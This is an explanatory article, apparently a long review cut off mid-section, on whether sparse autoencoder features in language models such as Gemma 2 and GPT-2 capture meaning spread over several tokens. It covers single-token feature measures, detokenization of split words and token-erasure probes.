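# Whether sparse autoencoder features extend from single tokens to multi-token subspaces in language models

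## Tokens, features and the meanings of "subspace"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers use to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. As it processes text, a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't interpret directly. An SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called features, and many have a meaning that people can describe. For example, one is active on Arabic script and another on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs.

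A standard SAE processes one token at a time, roughly a word, but much of a text's meaning belongs to no single word. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) concluded from one small experiment with two of Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models that meaning sometimes spreads over several tokens and that "semantic subspaces are the better level of analysis". They extended a method that Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) had applied to single-token words in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Whether the conclusion holds depends on what a feature can encode and on what "subspace" means, since researchers use the word for at least four things.

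### From text to vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own entries, so "happy child" normally makes two tokens. A rarer word may be split into pieces. For example, if the vocabulary has no entry for "mandolin", the tokenizer might split it into "mand" and "olin", neither of which means a musical instrument. Even a single character can become more than one token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a very small language model at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an Arabic letter that the tokenizer splits into two tokens. A token's position is its place in the text.

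At each position the model keeps one vector, called the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, the smaller of the two models in Son and colleagues' experiment, this vector has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector that depends on the token alone. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the residual stream as a running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far.

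Each layer has two parts. One, the MLP, works on each position separately. The other, attention, moves information between positions, and it does so in three steps. For each position $j$ an attention head computes a value vector from the residual stream, $v_j = W_V x_j$. For the receiving position $t$ it then mixes the value vectors of that position and all earlier ones, with weights $A_{t,j}$ that sum to one:

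$$r_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, v_j$$

Finally, the head multiplies the mixture by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the product to the residual stream at $t$. If the head at "child" gives "happy" a weight of 0.7, most of what it adds at "child" comes from "happy".

Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "child" can depend on the earlier word "happy", but not the reverse. Without attention, no information would move between positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers can predict the next token only from the present one, learning for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". They also avoid the common term "embedding" for the residual stream, partly because they think that part of the stream at one position is often reserved for information about other tokens. The vector at "child" is therefore the model's working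 state at that point in the text, and it reflects more than the word "child".

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Researchers who use SAEs generally assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to represent more concepts than that. An SAE's dictionary therefore has many more entries than the activation vector has dimensions.

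*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra features in overlapping directions, with some interference between them, which is called superposition. The experiment used synthetic data, and it remains a hypothesis that full-sized language models also use superposition. The case for SAEs rests on that hypothesis.

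Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, gives a typical set of equations. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers, the SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gemma Scope* compute

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It turns $x$ into $M$ feature activations, with $M$ much larger than $n$ (16,384 or more for Gemma-2-2B), and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder. Each feature $i$ has its own column of $W_{dec}$, its decoder vector $d_i$, and the decoder adds up these vectors in proportion to how active their features are. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $b$ to minimise

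$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0$$

where the first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector and the second counts the active features, at a price of $\lambda$ each. Earlier SAEs, among them those of Bricken and colleagues, charge for the sum of the activations instead of their number. The outcome is similar: a few active features per position. When Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, the largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token.

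A small example shows the effect of the sparsity penalty. The activation vector has two numbers, and the dictionary has three features, with decoder vectors (1, 0) for "child", (0, 1) for "happy mood" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy child". The names are for convenience, since training supplies none. The encoder uses the same three vectors, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), and there are no offsets. As in Gemma Scope, $\sigma$ leaves any value above a threshold unchanged and replaces the rest with zero. The threshold is 4.5 for every feature, and $\lambda$ is 2.

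| Vector at the position of "child" | Encoder values before the threshold | Feature activations | Rebuilt vector | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0): no trace of "happy" | (5, 0, 3) | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0) | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| (3, 4): strong trace of "happy" | (3, 4, 5) | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| (5, 1): faint trace of "happy" | (5, 1, 3.8) | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0) | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The vector (3, 4) can also be described exactly as three units of "child" plus four of "happy mood", but that uses two features and incurs a penalty of 4. The penalty on active features therefore favours a dedicated entry for the combination, provided the combination is common enough in the training text. For (5, 1), the same penalty discourages recording context. An exact description would again incur a penalty of 4, so dropping the faint trace of "happy" and accepting an error of 1 gives a lower total. The trace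 is then missing from the list of active features, although it remains in the model's activation.

Lieberum and colleagues call the directions a sparse autoencoder learns "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts the model uses. In most of the literature, "feature" refers to both. The distinction matters when a feature seems to be missing, because the model may use a concept that the autoencoder did not learn.

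### Every position is a separate training example

The loss above applies to one vector at one position. To train their SAEs, Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million stretches of text, took the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each and shuffled them, so that each training batch mixed vectors from many unrelated texts. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled theirs in buckets of about a million. The shuffled data do not preserve the order of the vectors, and the loss does not reward any connection between the features at "happy" and those at "child".

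*Priors in Time* (2025) puts this in statistical terms. Because the sparsity penalty is summed over positions, the training objective amounts to an assumption that positions are independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, an SAE should need about as many active features at the five-hundredth token as at the fifth. If concepts accumulate as a text goes on, a number of active features that suffices early may be too small later. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes more modestly that standard features do not explicitly expose information carried across tokens. Some newer designs change the objective, such as Temporal SAEs, which encourage part of the dictionary to stay steady between neighbouring tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) objects that they too learn to reproduce the states of individual tokens. Others depart further by training on the average vector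 of a span, a run of consecutive tokens treated as one unit, as in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026).

A standard SAE has access to context through the vector it receives. Attention has already acted on the vector at "child" by the time the SAE receives it, so any information attention wrote there about "happy" is part of the input. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct of that information adds to its reconstruction error.

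### How a feature gets its label

Training produces feature directions identified only by number. To name a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record how active the feature is at each token, and read the passages where it is most active. Templeton and colleagues read the 20 text inputs that activated a feature most strongly. They labeled one feature "Golden Gate Bridge" because nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge.

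Interpreting features by hand is slow, so Cunningham and colleagues automated it. A language model reads samples of text on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other samples, and the feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Scores vary considerably. Of the first five features in one dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so the second description had no predictive value.

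A label based on a feature's strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues found that 98% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature was highly active were in Arabic script, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. A list of top tokens also leaves out the surrounding text that made the feature active, a weakness that matters more for phrases. Cunningham and colleagues describe several features whose typical token is the apostrophe, but one responds to it in words such as "we'll" and another in words such as "don't". Judged by top tokens alone, they would all be labeled "apostrophe". In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues counted over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text.

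Lan and colleagues group features by concept in a similar way. They search for features whose top five activating tokens belong to a category, so a feature active on "rage" can go in the "emotions" group. This is practical for thousands of features, but it sorts them by the token where they are active and ignores anything else they encode.

### Where a feature is active and what it encodes

It is easy to confuse whether a feature is active at a single position with whether its content concerns a single token. A feature can be active at only one position but concern several tokens, or be active at several positions but concern only one token.

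A feature that is active at "child" in "happy child" but not at "child" in "the child" has content involving two tokens, even though it is active at only one, because only the earlier word separates the two cases. The Arabic feature can be active at token after token down a whole page, but its content is mostly the script, which each token shows by itself. A long run of activity is therefore poor evidence of multi-token meaning, which belongs to a split word, a phrase or a passage and to none of its tokens alone. Bricken and colleagues' DNA feature is a better example. Because the token "CAT" can be part of a genetic sequence or an ordinary word in capitals, they used groups of at least two tokens when they tested what the feature responds to. The feature may also stay silent for the first few tokens of a sequence, when there is little context to identify it as DNA.

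A simple check is to hold the token fixed and change the text before it. A feature that responds the same way each time encodes the token. If the response changes, the feature depends on the context, but it may not encode a phrase. For example, when "bank" follows "river", a feature may use the context only to encode which sense of "bank" is meant, which is still the meaning of one word.

"Happy child" is the easy case because its meaning is close to the combined meanings of its two words. A model could keep "happy" and "child" as separate features, at one position or two, and lose little. A split word such as "mandolin" is harder. At "mand" the model has not yet processed "olin" and can at best predict it, so the whole word is first available at the final piece. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) therefore tests probes, which are simple classifiers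 trained on activations, at the last token of split words and of names.

Idioms such as "he kicked the bucket", which uses ordinary words to mean that he died, raise a further difficulty. The meaning may still be unclear at "bucket", since the sentence could continue "across the yard". The model cannot revise the vector at "bucket" once it has read further. If later words settle the meaning, the settled meaning can only appear at their positions, outside the phrase.

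### Four things called a subspace

Son and colleagues use "semantic subspace" for a collection of words under one concept, such as "happy" and "sad" under "emotions". They use these words to select a group of SAE features for comparison, following the method of Lan and colleagues. They also join words from two concepts, as in their example "happy child", to form what they call multi-token subspaces. A semantic subspace in this sense is a list and need not be a subspace in the mathematical sense. It bears on whether researchers can learn more from a group of features than from its individual members.

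In linear algebra, a subspace contains every vector that can result from adding and scaling a given set of directions. The subspace generated by a group of decoder vectors can therefore include the directions of features outside the group. In the miniature dictionary above, a group made up of "child" and "happy child" leaves out "happy mood", but their vectors, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), generate the whole plane, including the direction for "happy mood". This matters for ablation, which means removing the group from the model. If the activation is (0, 5) and only "happy mood" is active, switching off the two features in the group changes nothing, but deleting the subspace they generate leaves (0, 0). Anyone making a claim about what a group of features does to a model has to specify which of these operations they mean.

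Some concepts may need more than one direction even at a single token position. Lan and colleagues cite work that found features for the months arranged in a circle in several models, and a circle needs two dimensions. Such multi-dimensional features are a reason to doubt that single directions are always the right unit. They have no particular connection with the number of tokens, since the word "March" can need two dimensions by itself.

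In the last usage, the subspace is the span of activation vectors from several positions, with no SAE involved. The vectors at "happy" and "child", for example, span a subspace of at most two dimensions within the 2,304-dimensional residual stream. The number of tokens matters here, because such a subspace can hold information that neither position holds alone. However, a linear subspace does not record which vector came from which position. This usage bears most directly on whether meaning is spread over positions.

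### Three claims to test

Son and colleagues' conclusion combines claims that need different kinds of evidence.

1. Features at single positions carry multi-token meaning. Supporting evidence would be features that respond to a phrase and not to its last word in other company. Evidence against would be phrase meaning that other methods can read from the activations and that the SAE's features miss.

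2. Groups of features are a better unit of analysis than single features. "Better" needs a task, such as predicting or changing what the model writes, on which researchers compare the two. There is some tension with the claim about single positions: the more phrase meaning individual features already carry, the weaker one of the reasons for moving to groups becomes.

3. Groups that are alike in meaning have like effects on the model. Son and colleagues write that similar subspaces "tend to interact similarly with LLMs", which could refer to how models represent a concept or to what the representation does. Only the latter is a claim about effects, and testing it requires an intervention, either ablation or steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output.

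Similar activity does not show that two features have similar effects. Bricken and colleagues compared a pair of features from two separately trained small models. Both were active on the same abbreviation for a scientific journal, and their activations had a correlation of 0.98. Yet the weights with which they raised or lowered each possible next token were negatively correlated across the whole vocabulary. This disagreement came from tokens that were unlikely to appear anyway. Both features strongly promoted the full stop that follows the abbreviation, so in practice they had the same effect on the text.

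## Features that fire on a single token

If most SAE features respond only to particular words, SAE features can capture little multi-token meaning. Published estimates of this share range from about one in 800 to three in four. Both extremes come from the same public autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, so much of the difference is due to how researchers define and test for a single-token feature.

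### Three measures

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, use the strictest definition. They take the 20 entries at the top of a feature's activation list and compute

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{purity} = \frac{m}{20}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations and $m$ is the number of entries that are forms of the most common word. If the highest activation is 10, the next is 6, and 14 of the 20 entries are forms of "triangle", the gap is 0.4 and the purity 0.7. A feature qualifies with a gap of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6, and a top token that is a complete word.

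In GPT-2 small, 364 of about 295,000 features qualify, or 0.12%. (Cho and colleagues give 1.48% because they divide the count for all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer.) The complete-word rule has the largest effect. Without it, 4,227 features pass, and most of the extra ones respond to word fragments. These are still unlikely to carry phrase meaning, except perhaps where the fragment is the last piece of a split word. The gap rule is also strict, since a feature that is equally active on "triangle" and "Triangle" has a gap of zero and fails.

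Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, use a looser measure called token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens. A feature can therefore score high and still respond to 30 different tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, instead test whether a token activates a feature with no other text around it.

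### What a lone token activates

Dooms and Wilhelm ran each token in GPT-2's vocabulary through the model by itself, preceded only by the start-of-text marker. In the SAE for layer 8, 76% of features activated on at least one lone token. Dooms and Wilhelm then used these activations to predict which tokens would activate each feature in longer text. Among the features that had activated, the token that activated the feature most strongly was a correct prediction for 39%. At least one lone token was correct for 66%, or about half of all features in the SAE.

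They also labeled the first 21 features of that SAE by hand. By their labels, 13 respond to one token or a small set of tokens, such as "told", "recipe" or "weeks/months/years". A few depend on the previous token, such as features that fire on the "s" in "20s" or on whatever follows "sorry".

The forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* describes the 24% as the share of features that respond to no short run of tokens. This condition is stricter than responding to no single token, and it would exclude features for common phrases, which are good candidates for multi-token meaning. The test can also miss the effect of context on the other 76%. For example, a feature may activate on "bank" alone but much more strongly on "bank" after "river".

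Dooms and Wilhelm trace the token features to an imbalance in the training data. Some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others, so an SAE can reduce its average error most by learning them precisely. In line with this, the SAEs reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones, and with fewer features.

The imbalance matters more because a token's vector in context stays close to the vector that token produces alone. In Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the vector at the end of a prompt was closest to the vector for the prompt's last token, or for a near-identical token, more than 20% of the time. However, the contextual part of a vector can be small, like the faint trace of "happy" in the earlier example, and still matter for the model's predictions. According to the forum version, a model would predict text less well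 if it used the single-token vectors as approximations.

Ma and colleagues derive a second cause, which does not depend on how common a token is. They model the activation during some behaviour, such as reasoning, as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is variation spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The variation stands for the many ways of phrasing the same reasoning. With a penalty of $\lambda$ on the sum of the activations, the best sparse code reduces each coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and drops any that are smaller. The cue keeps the value $\max(a - \lambda/2,\, 0)$. The expected squared length of what remains of the variation is at most

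$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 4, $\lambda$ is 2 and the variation covers 100 directions. The cue survives with a value of 3. Each coordinate of the variation is typically around 0.4, well under the cut-off of 1, so at most 1.4% of the variation's squared length survives. The calculation assumes a dictionary with exactly one entry per direction, with all entries at right angles to each other. A real SAE has spare entries and can use one for a common combination, as in the "happy child" example, so the result explains a tendency but doesn't limit what a feature can encode.

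### Taking the token out

The lone-token vector is known in advance, so an SAE need not spend features on it. Dooms and Wilhelm add a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The encoder stays the same, and the decoder becomes

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t)$$

where $t$ is the token at that position. Each entry of the table starts from the activation its token produces alone, and training then adjusts it.

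In GPT-2 small, these tokenized SAEs matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features, and reached it six to ten times sooner in training. Fewer than 5% of their features responded strongly to any token on its own. The gain held in the larger Pythia-1.4B, although training there was short. At layer 12, replacing the model's activations with the tokenized SAE's reconstruction raised prediction error by 4.5%, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary SAE.

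There is less evidence on whether the remaining features have richer meanings. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one design, but Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary. Their examples include features for the full names of famous people and for a number followed by a unit such as "feet". Many of the rest still concern two or three neighbouring tokens. Tokenized SAEs also tend to have more dead features, which are almost never active. Between 10% and 50% of their features were dead across layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 small.

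The lookup table in *Tokenized SAEs* may hold more than token identity. A commenter on the original post pointed out that if all number tokens have the same vector, a later part of the model that reads the entry for "9" is reading "number" in general. Temporal SAEs are motivated by a similar problem, that features are tied to individual tokens.

### Where single-token features are

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* reports a count of single-token features among 3.5 million features in five models, and Cho and colleagues cover 3.9 million in six. Both find that single-token features are concentrated in layer 0, which holds 331 of the 364 in GPT-2 small. This is close to inevitable because the GPT-2 autoencoder for layer 0 reads the residual stream before any attention has acted, when the vector contains only the token's embedding and its position. Layer 1 has 17 such features,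 layer 2 has four, and no later layer has more than three.

The dictionaries change abruptly at the same point. Cho and colleagues found that 86.8% of GPT-2's layer-0 features have no close match among the decoder vectors of layer 1, but only 16% of layer 1's features lack one in layer 2. Both studies interpret this as a boundary between token identity and processing that combines tokens. Token information must persist past this boundary, since Dooms and Wilhelm found so much of it at layer 8.

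Gemma-2-2B shows a similar break after layer 0, but its single-token features are spread over all 26 layers. Cho and colleagues identified these features with a different method, which selects those whose decoder vector aligns with one token's embedding much more than with any other's. The method selects at most 1% of the features in a layer, which flattens any peak, so the GPT-2 and Gemma patterns are not strictly comparable.

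The most striking number in both studies also depends on the method. When single-token features are identified by activation, they are about 46 times as common in Gemma Scope as in Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Llama Scope's SAEs were trained to keep a fixed number of features per position and were later converted to a threshold rule, which altered their activation values. Cho and colleagues attribute Llama Scope's near-zero count to that conversion. When single-token features are identified by decoder vector, they make up 0.55% of the total for Gemma-2-9B and 0.27% for Llama-3.1-8B, a ratio of only two to one.

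### Whether the model depends on them

Cho and colleagues also removed single-token features one at a time. Wherever feature $i$ was active, they subtracted its contribution $f_i d_i$ from the residual stream and ran the rest of the model. They then recorded the change in the logit of the feature's own token, where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. As a control, they removed other features with similar activation.

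Removing single-token features lowered the score significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layers, across seven pairings of model and SAE. Many of the effects are small. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the average fall was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last. Removing features in early layers disturbed the layers that followed more. The score is also a narrow measure. The model is predicting the next token at the position of "Manhattan", so a lower score for "Manhattan" there means that the model is less likely to repeat the word. It does not establish that the model needs the feature to understand the word.

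The effect of removing a feature also varies with the SAE family. When a feature was removed in Gemma 2, its token's rank among possible outputs, read at the same layer, stayed within twice its old value for 62% to 71% of features. For Llama Scope the figure was 96% to 98%, possibly because other features compensate for the missing one. But Cho and colleagues tested Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model built on it, so the difference could come from the model rather than the SAEs.

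Comparisons within one model are more informative:

- For 627 pairs of features tied to the same token, removal lowered the token's final rank by 278 places on average with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest activations in each batch. With Gemma Scope, which uses a threshold, the average was 196.
- For 142 tokens at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of equal size, the threshold design had the larger effect: 311 places against 200 for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features.

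Since the direction reverses, the rule for choosing active features cannot be the whole explanation. Dictionary size, training data and other details of training remain possible explanations. The sparsity budget also matters, at least for SAEs with a fixed number of active features. When that number fell from 100 to 25, the average damage from removing one feature rose fourfold. With fewer active features, each accounts for more of the vector. Two features with the same label can therefore differ in their effects because of how researchers trained the SAEs, which complicates any claim that features with similar meanings have similar effects.

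### Tokens that activate "reasoning" features

Features for abstract behaviour would be better candidates for multi-token meaning than features for "Manhattan". Ma and colleagues tested features that appeared to track reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated worked reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's top tokens, usually three, into 64-token passages of ordinary text.

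In the 14 main configurations, the insertions significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of these features. These percentages include small effects and use each feature's best result from eight ways of inserting text. Some of those ways insert two- or three-token phrases, so a feature that needs a phrase can count as driven by tokens. The Gemma 2 models, the family Son and colleagues used in their experiment, were less sensitive, with 43% to 56% of features responding and at most 8% showing a large effect.

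Token concentration varied just as widely. Depending on the configuration, 30% to 78% of the candidates had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens. At layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, on mathematical reasoning, only 32% of candidates were that concentrated, but insertions activated 90%.

Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examine 248 of the features that insertion had not affected. It wrote ordinary text meant to activate each feature and paraphrases of reasoning meant to silence it, and it classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. The result still offers some support for multi-token features, because one feature was active on sentences built like "To do this, I first need to…", whether they concerned a plan for an answer or hikers crossing a mountain pass, and no single token accounts for that pattern. The feature stopped firing when a paraphrase kept the sense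 but changed the wording, so it encodes phrasing that spans several tokens rather than meaning.

### What a top-token label hides

All these measures start from the tokens that activate a feature, so, like top-token labels, they can miss what the feature encodes about context. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) gives a typical example in its analysis of "apples" in the sentence "I love apples but hate oranges completely". The researchers named each feature after whatever its top five tokens had in common, which gave labels such as "plural nouns" and words ending in "s". But the model has already processed "I love" when it reaches "apples", so a feature could encode something the speaker likes. If that feature's strongest examples were "apples", "dogs" and "films", the same procedure would probably label it "plural nouns". Bricken and colleagues' many features for "the" may likewise encode the kind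 of text around it.

In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, their method classed two features from different SAEs as single-token features for "al". But the features' automatic descriptions are "the word et" and "et al. citation abbreviation", so at least one of them seems to mark a two-word phrase at its last token.

A feature's effect on the output can be more informative than its label. Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that is active only on apostrophes and found that the prediction of "s" fell most, so the feature helps predict what follows the apostrophe. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines a different kind of feature, one that is active on a large share of tokens and hard to interpret from its activations. When the researchers deleted the subspace these features span and trained a new SAE on what remained, almost no such features formed, which suggests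 that the originals reflected something in the model.

A feature that is active inside questions beginning with "which" is a useful test case. Researchers have traced how the model computes it from the word "which", and the feature helps predict the question mark. In "Which city has the largest port?" it can be active at "city", "largest" and "port", so its top tokens may have nothing in common. The purity rule would then correctly exclude it from the single-token features, but a researcher working from top tokens might dismiss it as meaningless. The lone-token test could count it as a token feature, because "which" alone may be enough to activate it. Inserting "which" at the start of an ordinary passage could also activate it, even though it encodes being inside an unfinished question rather than any single word. Comparing its activation on "city" after "which" and after "the" would show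 that it depends on context.

### How many candidates remain

| Test | Features tested | Tied to tokens | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, purity and complete word (Cho and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, all 12 layers | 0.12% | 99.88% |
| Response to a lone token (Dooms and Wilhelm) | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 76% | 24% |
| Response to inserted tokens (Ma and colleagues) | 100 reasoning candidates per configuration, 14 main configurations | 45–90% | 10–55% |
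| Token concentration above 0.5 (Ma and colleagues) | The same | 30–78% | 22–70% |

The percentages in the last column measure different things. Ma and colleagues chose their features for how well they separate two kinds of text, so their figures are weak evidence about a dictionary as a whole. The other two studies used the same family of SAEs, but at layer 8 Cho and colleagues found one single-token feature among 24,576, while Dooms and Wilhelm found that three-quarters of features responded to a lone token. Both can be right because a feature such as "weeks/months/years" responds to any of the three words, but no single word dominates its activations.

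The features not classed as single-token are also a mixture. They can include features for groups of related words or word fragments, dead features and features with no clear meaning, as well as any that encode a phrase. Some features classed as single-token, like the one for "et al.", may belong with the phrase features.

Dooms and Wilhelm came closest to a direct test. They took the passage that activated a feature most and looked for the shortest ending that still brought the feature to 90% of its maximum activation. More features needed only one token in ordinary SAEs than in tokenized SAEs, which had more features that needed at least three. Some of those multi-token features may use the earlier tokens only to determine the meaning of the last word, as the feature for "bank" after "river" does.

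## Where a language model keeps the meaning of several tokens

An SAE feature can encode the combined meaning of several tokens only if that meaning is present in the vector the SAE receives. If the model gathers the meaning of "mandolin" into the vector at "olin", an SAE that processes this vector alone can have a feature for the instrument. If part of the meaning stays at "mand", no such SAE can capture all of it, however large its dictionary. Even when the model gathers the full meaning into one vector, the SAE may not learn a feature for it, because the sparsity penalty can remove weak contextual information.

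To test whether a model gathers the meaning of several tokens at one position, researchers can decode the meaning from the vector there, or intervene on that vector to show that the rest of the model relies on it. Decoding is weaker evidence, since a vector can contain information that the model never uses. The evidence also differs between words split into several tokens, fixed expressions, free combinations such as "happy child", and whole passages.

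### Split words

Researchers call the assembly of words from tokens "detokenization". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to the discovery of neurons that respond to words such as "Libertarian", which the tokenizer splits into "Libert" and "arian".

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied the process mainly in Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens among the words, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. They then classified each item by comparing the vector at its last token with its four nearest neighbours among labeled examples. At layer 13, this method distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy. Accuracy reached only 61% with the second-to-last token of longer words, so most of the signal appears once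 the word is complete.

The researchers used two methods to find out which word the vector encodes. For words with their own vocabulary entry, they split the word artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the vector at "ts" was closer to the embedding of "cats" than to any other token's. Other words have no embedding to compare, so they prompted the model to repeat the word, inserted the last token's vector into the prompt, and checked whether the model wrote out the whole word.

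| Words tested in Llama-2-7B | Recovered at the best layers | Recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, split artificially | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typo | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Words outside the vocabulary | 64% (layers 5–7) | 77.4% |

The meaning of the remaining 22.6% of words outside the vocabulary may stay spread across their tokens. The method could also fail on a vector that does encode the word, because the model never received such vectors as input during training.

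Interventions show that the model uses the assembled word. Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and had the model complete "The capital of … is". It answered correctly 88% of the time. In about 5% of layers, the MLP's output at the last piece matched the whole name. Accuracy fell to 41% when the researchers removed those outputs, but only to 74% when they removed the same number of outputs at random.

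They also replaced the pieces of a word with a single vector, with little loss of accuracy. For each word they could decode, they turned the last token's vector into a new vocabulary entry, then refined the new entries in a short training run that left the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted the next token with 51.9% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for the original vocabulary. New entries made by averaging the embeddings of the pieces gave 47.3%.

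Models assemble a word from its pieces in two stages. Attention from the last piece to the earlier ones is high in the first two or three layers, then falls by up to 90% as the MLPs begin to supply the whole word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found the same split between attention and MLPs using activation patching, which transfers activations from one run of a model to another to see which ones matter. In Llama-2-7B they located both stages at layer 1, several layers before Kaplan and colleagues could decode most words. The results are compatible if the pieces combine at layer 1 but the result takes a few more layers to resemble the word's embedding.

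Busigin and Pinter found the two stages in twelve models from eight families. Assembly took one to five layers in models that represent token order with rotary encodings, which Gemma 2 uses, and five to ten in models with learned absolute encodings, which GPT-2 uses. If these two models follow the pattern, an SAE at an early layer of GPT-2 small receives many half-assembled words, whereas most layers of Gemma-2-2B come after assembly. The many token-bound features in GPT-2 small may therefore be a poor guide to the features in Gemma 2.

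### Erasure of the pieces

As a model forms a representation of a whole word at the word's last token, the word's individual tokens become harder to detect there. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* uses linear probes that take a vector and predict the token at its position, the next token, or one of the three previous tokens. The researchers trained separate probes for each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b on 428,000 tokens of general text. They then tested the probes on names in factual prompts, 5,063 of them for Llama-2-7b, and on tens of thousands of multi-token words from Wikipedia.

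In ordinary text, the probes' accuracy at identifying the current and previous tokens fell gradually over the layers. At the last token of a name or a multi-token word, it fell abruptly, by about layer 9. The probes could no longer recover "Star" or even "Wars" from the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars". Accuracy showed no comparable drop at the first and middle tokens of names, so the probes' lack of training on names probably did not cause the drop at the last token.

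Erasure is indirect evidence that a model gathers the meaning of a name from its tokens. It shows that a linear probe can no longer recover the individual tokens, but the meaning of the name may not have replaced them. Information about the tokens could also remain in a form that the probes did not learn to detect.

The researchers turned the effect into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$:

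$$\psi = \frac{D_0(q) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\big[s_1(t)\,D_1(t) + s_2(t)\,D_2(t)\big]}{2n+1}$$

Here $D_k(t)$ is the drop from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probability that a probe at position $t$ assigns to the correct token $k$ places back, where $k = 0$ is the token at $t$ itself. The sign $s_k(t)$ is $+1$ if that token is inside the sequence and $-1$ if it comes before the sequence. A sequence therefore scores high when these probabilities drop for tokens inside it but not for tokens before it.

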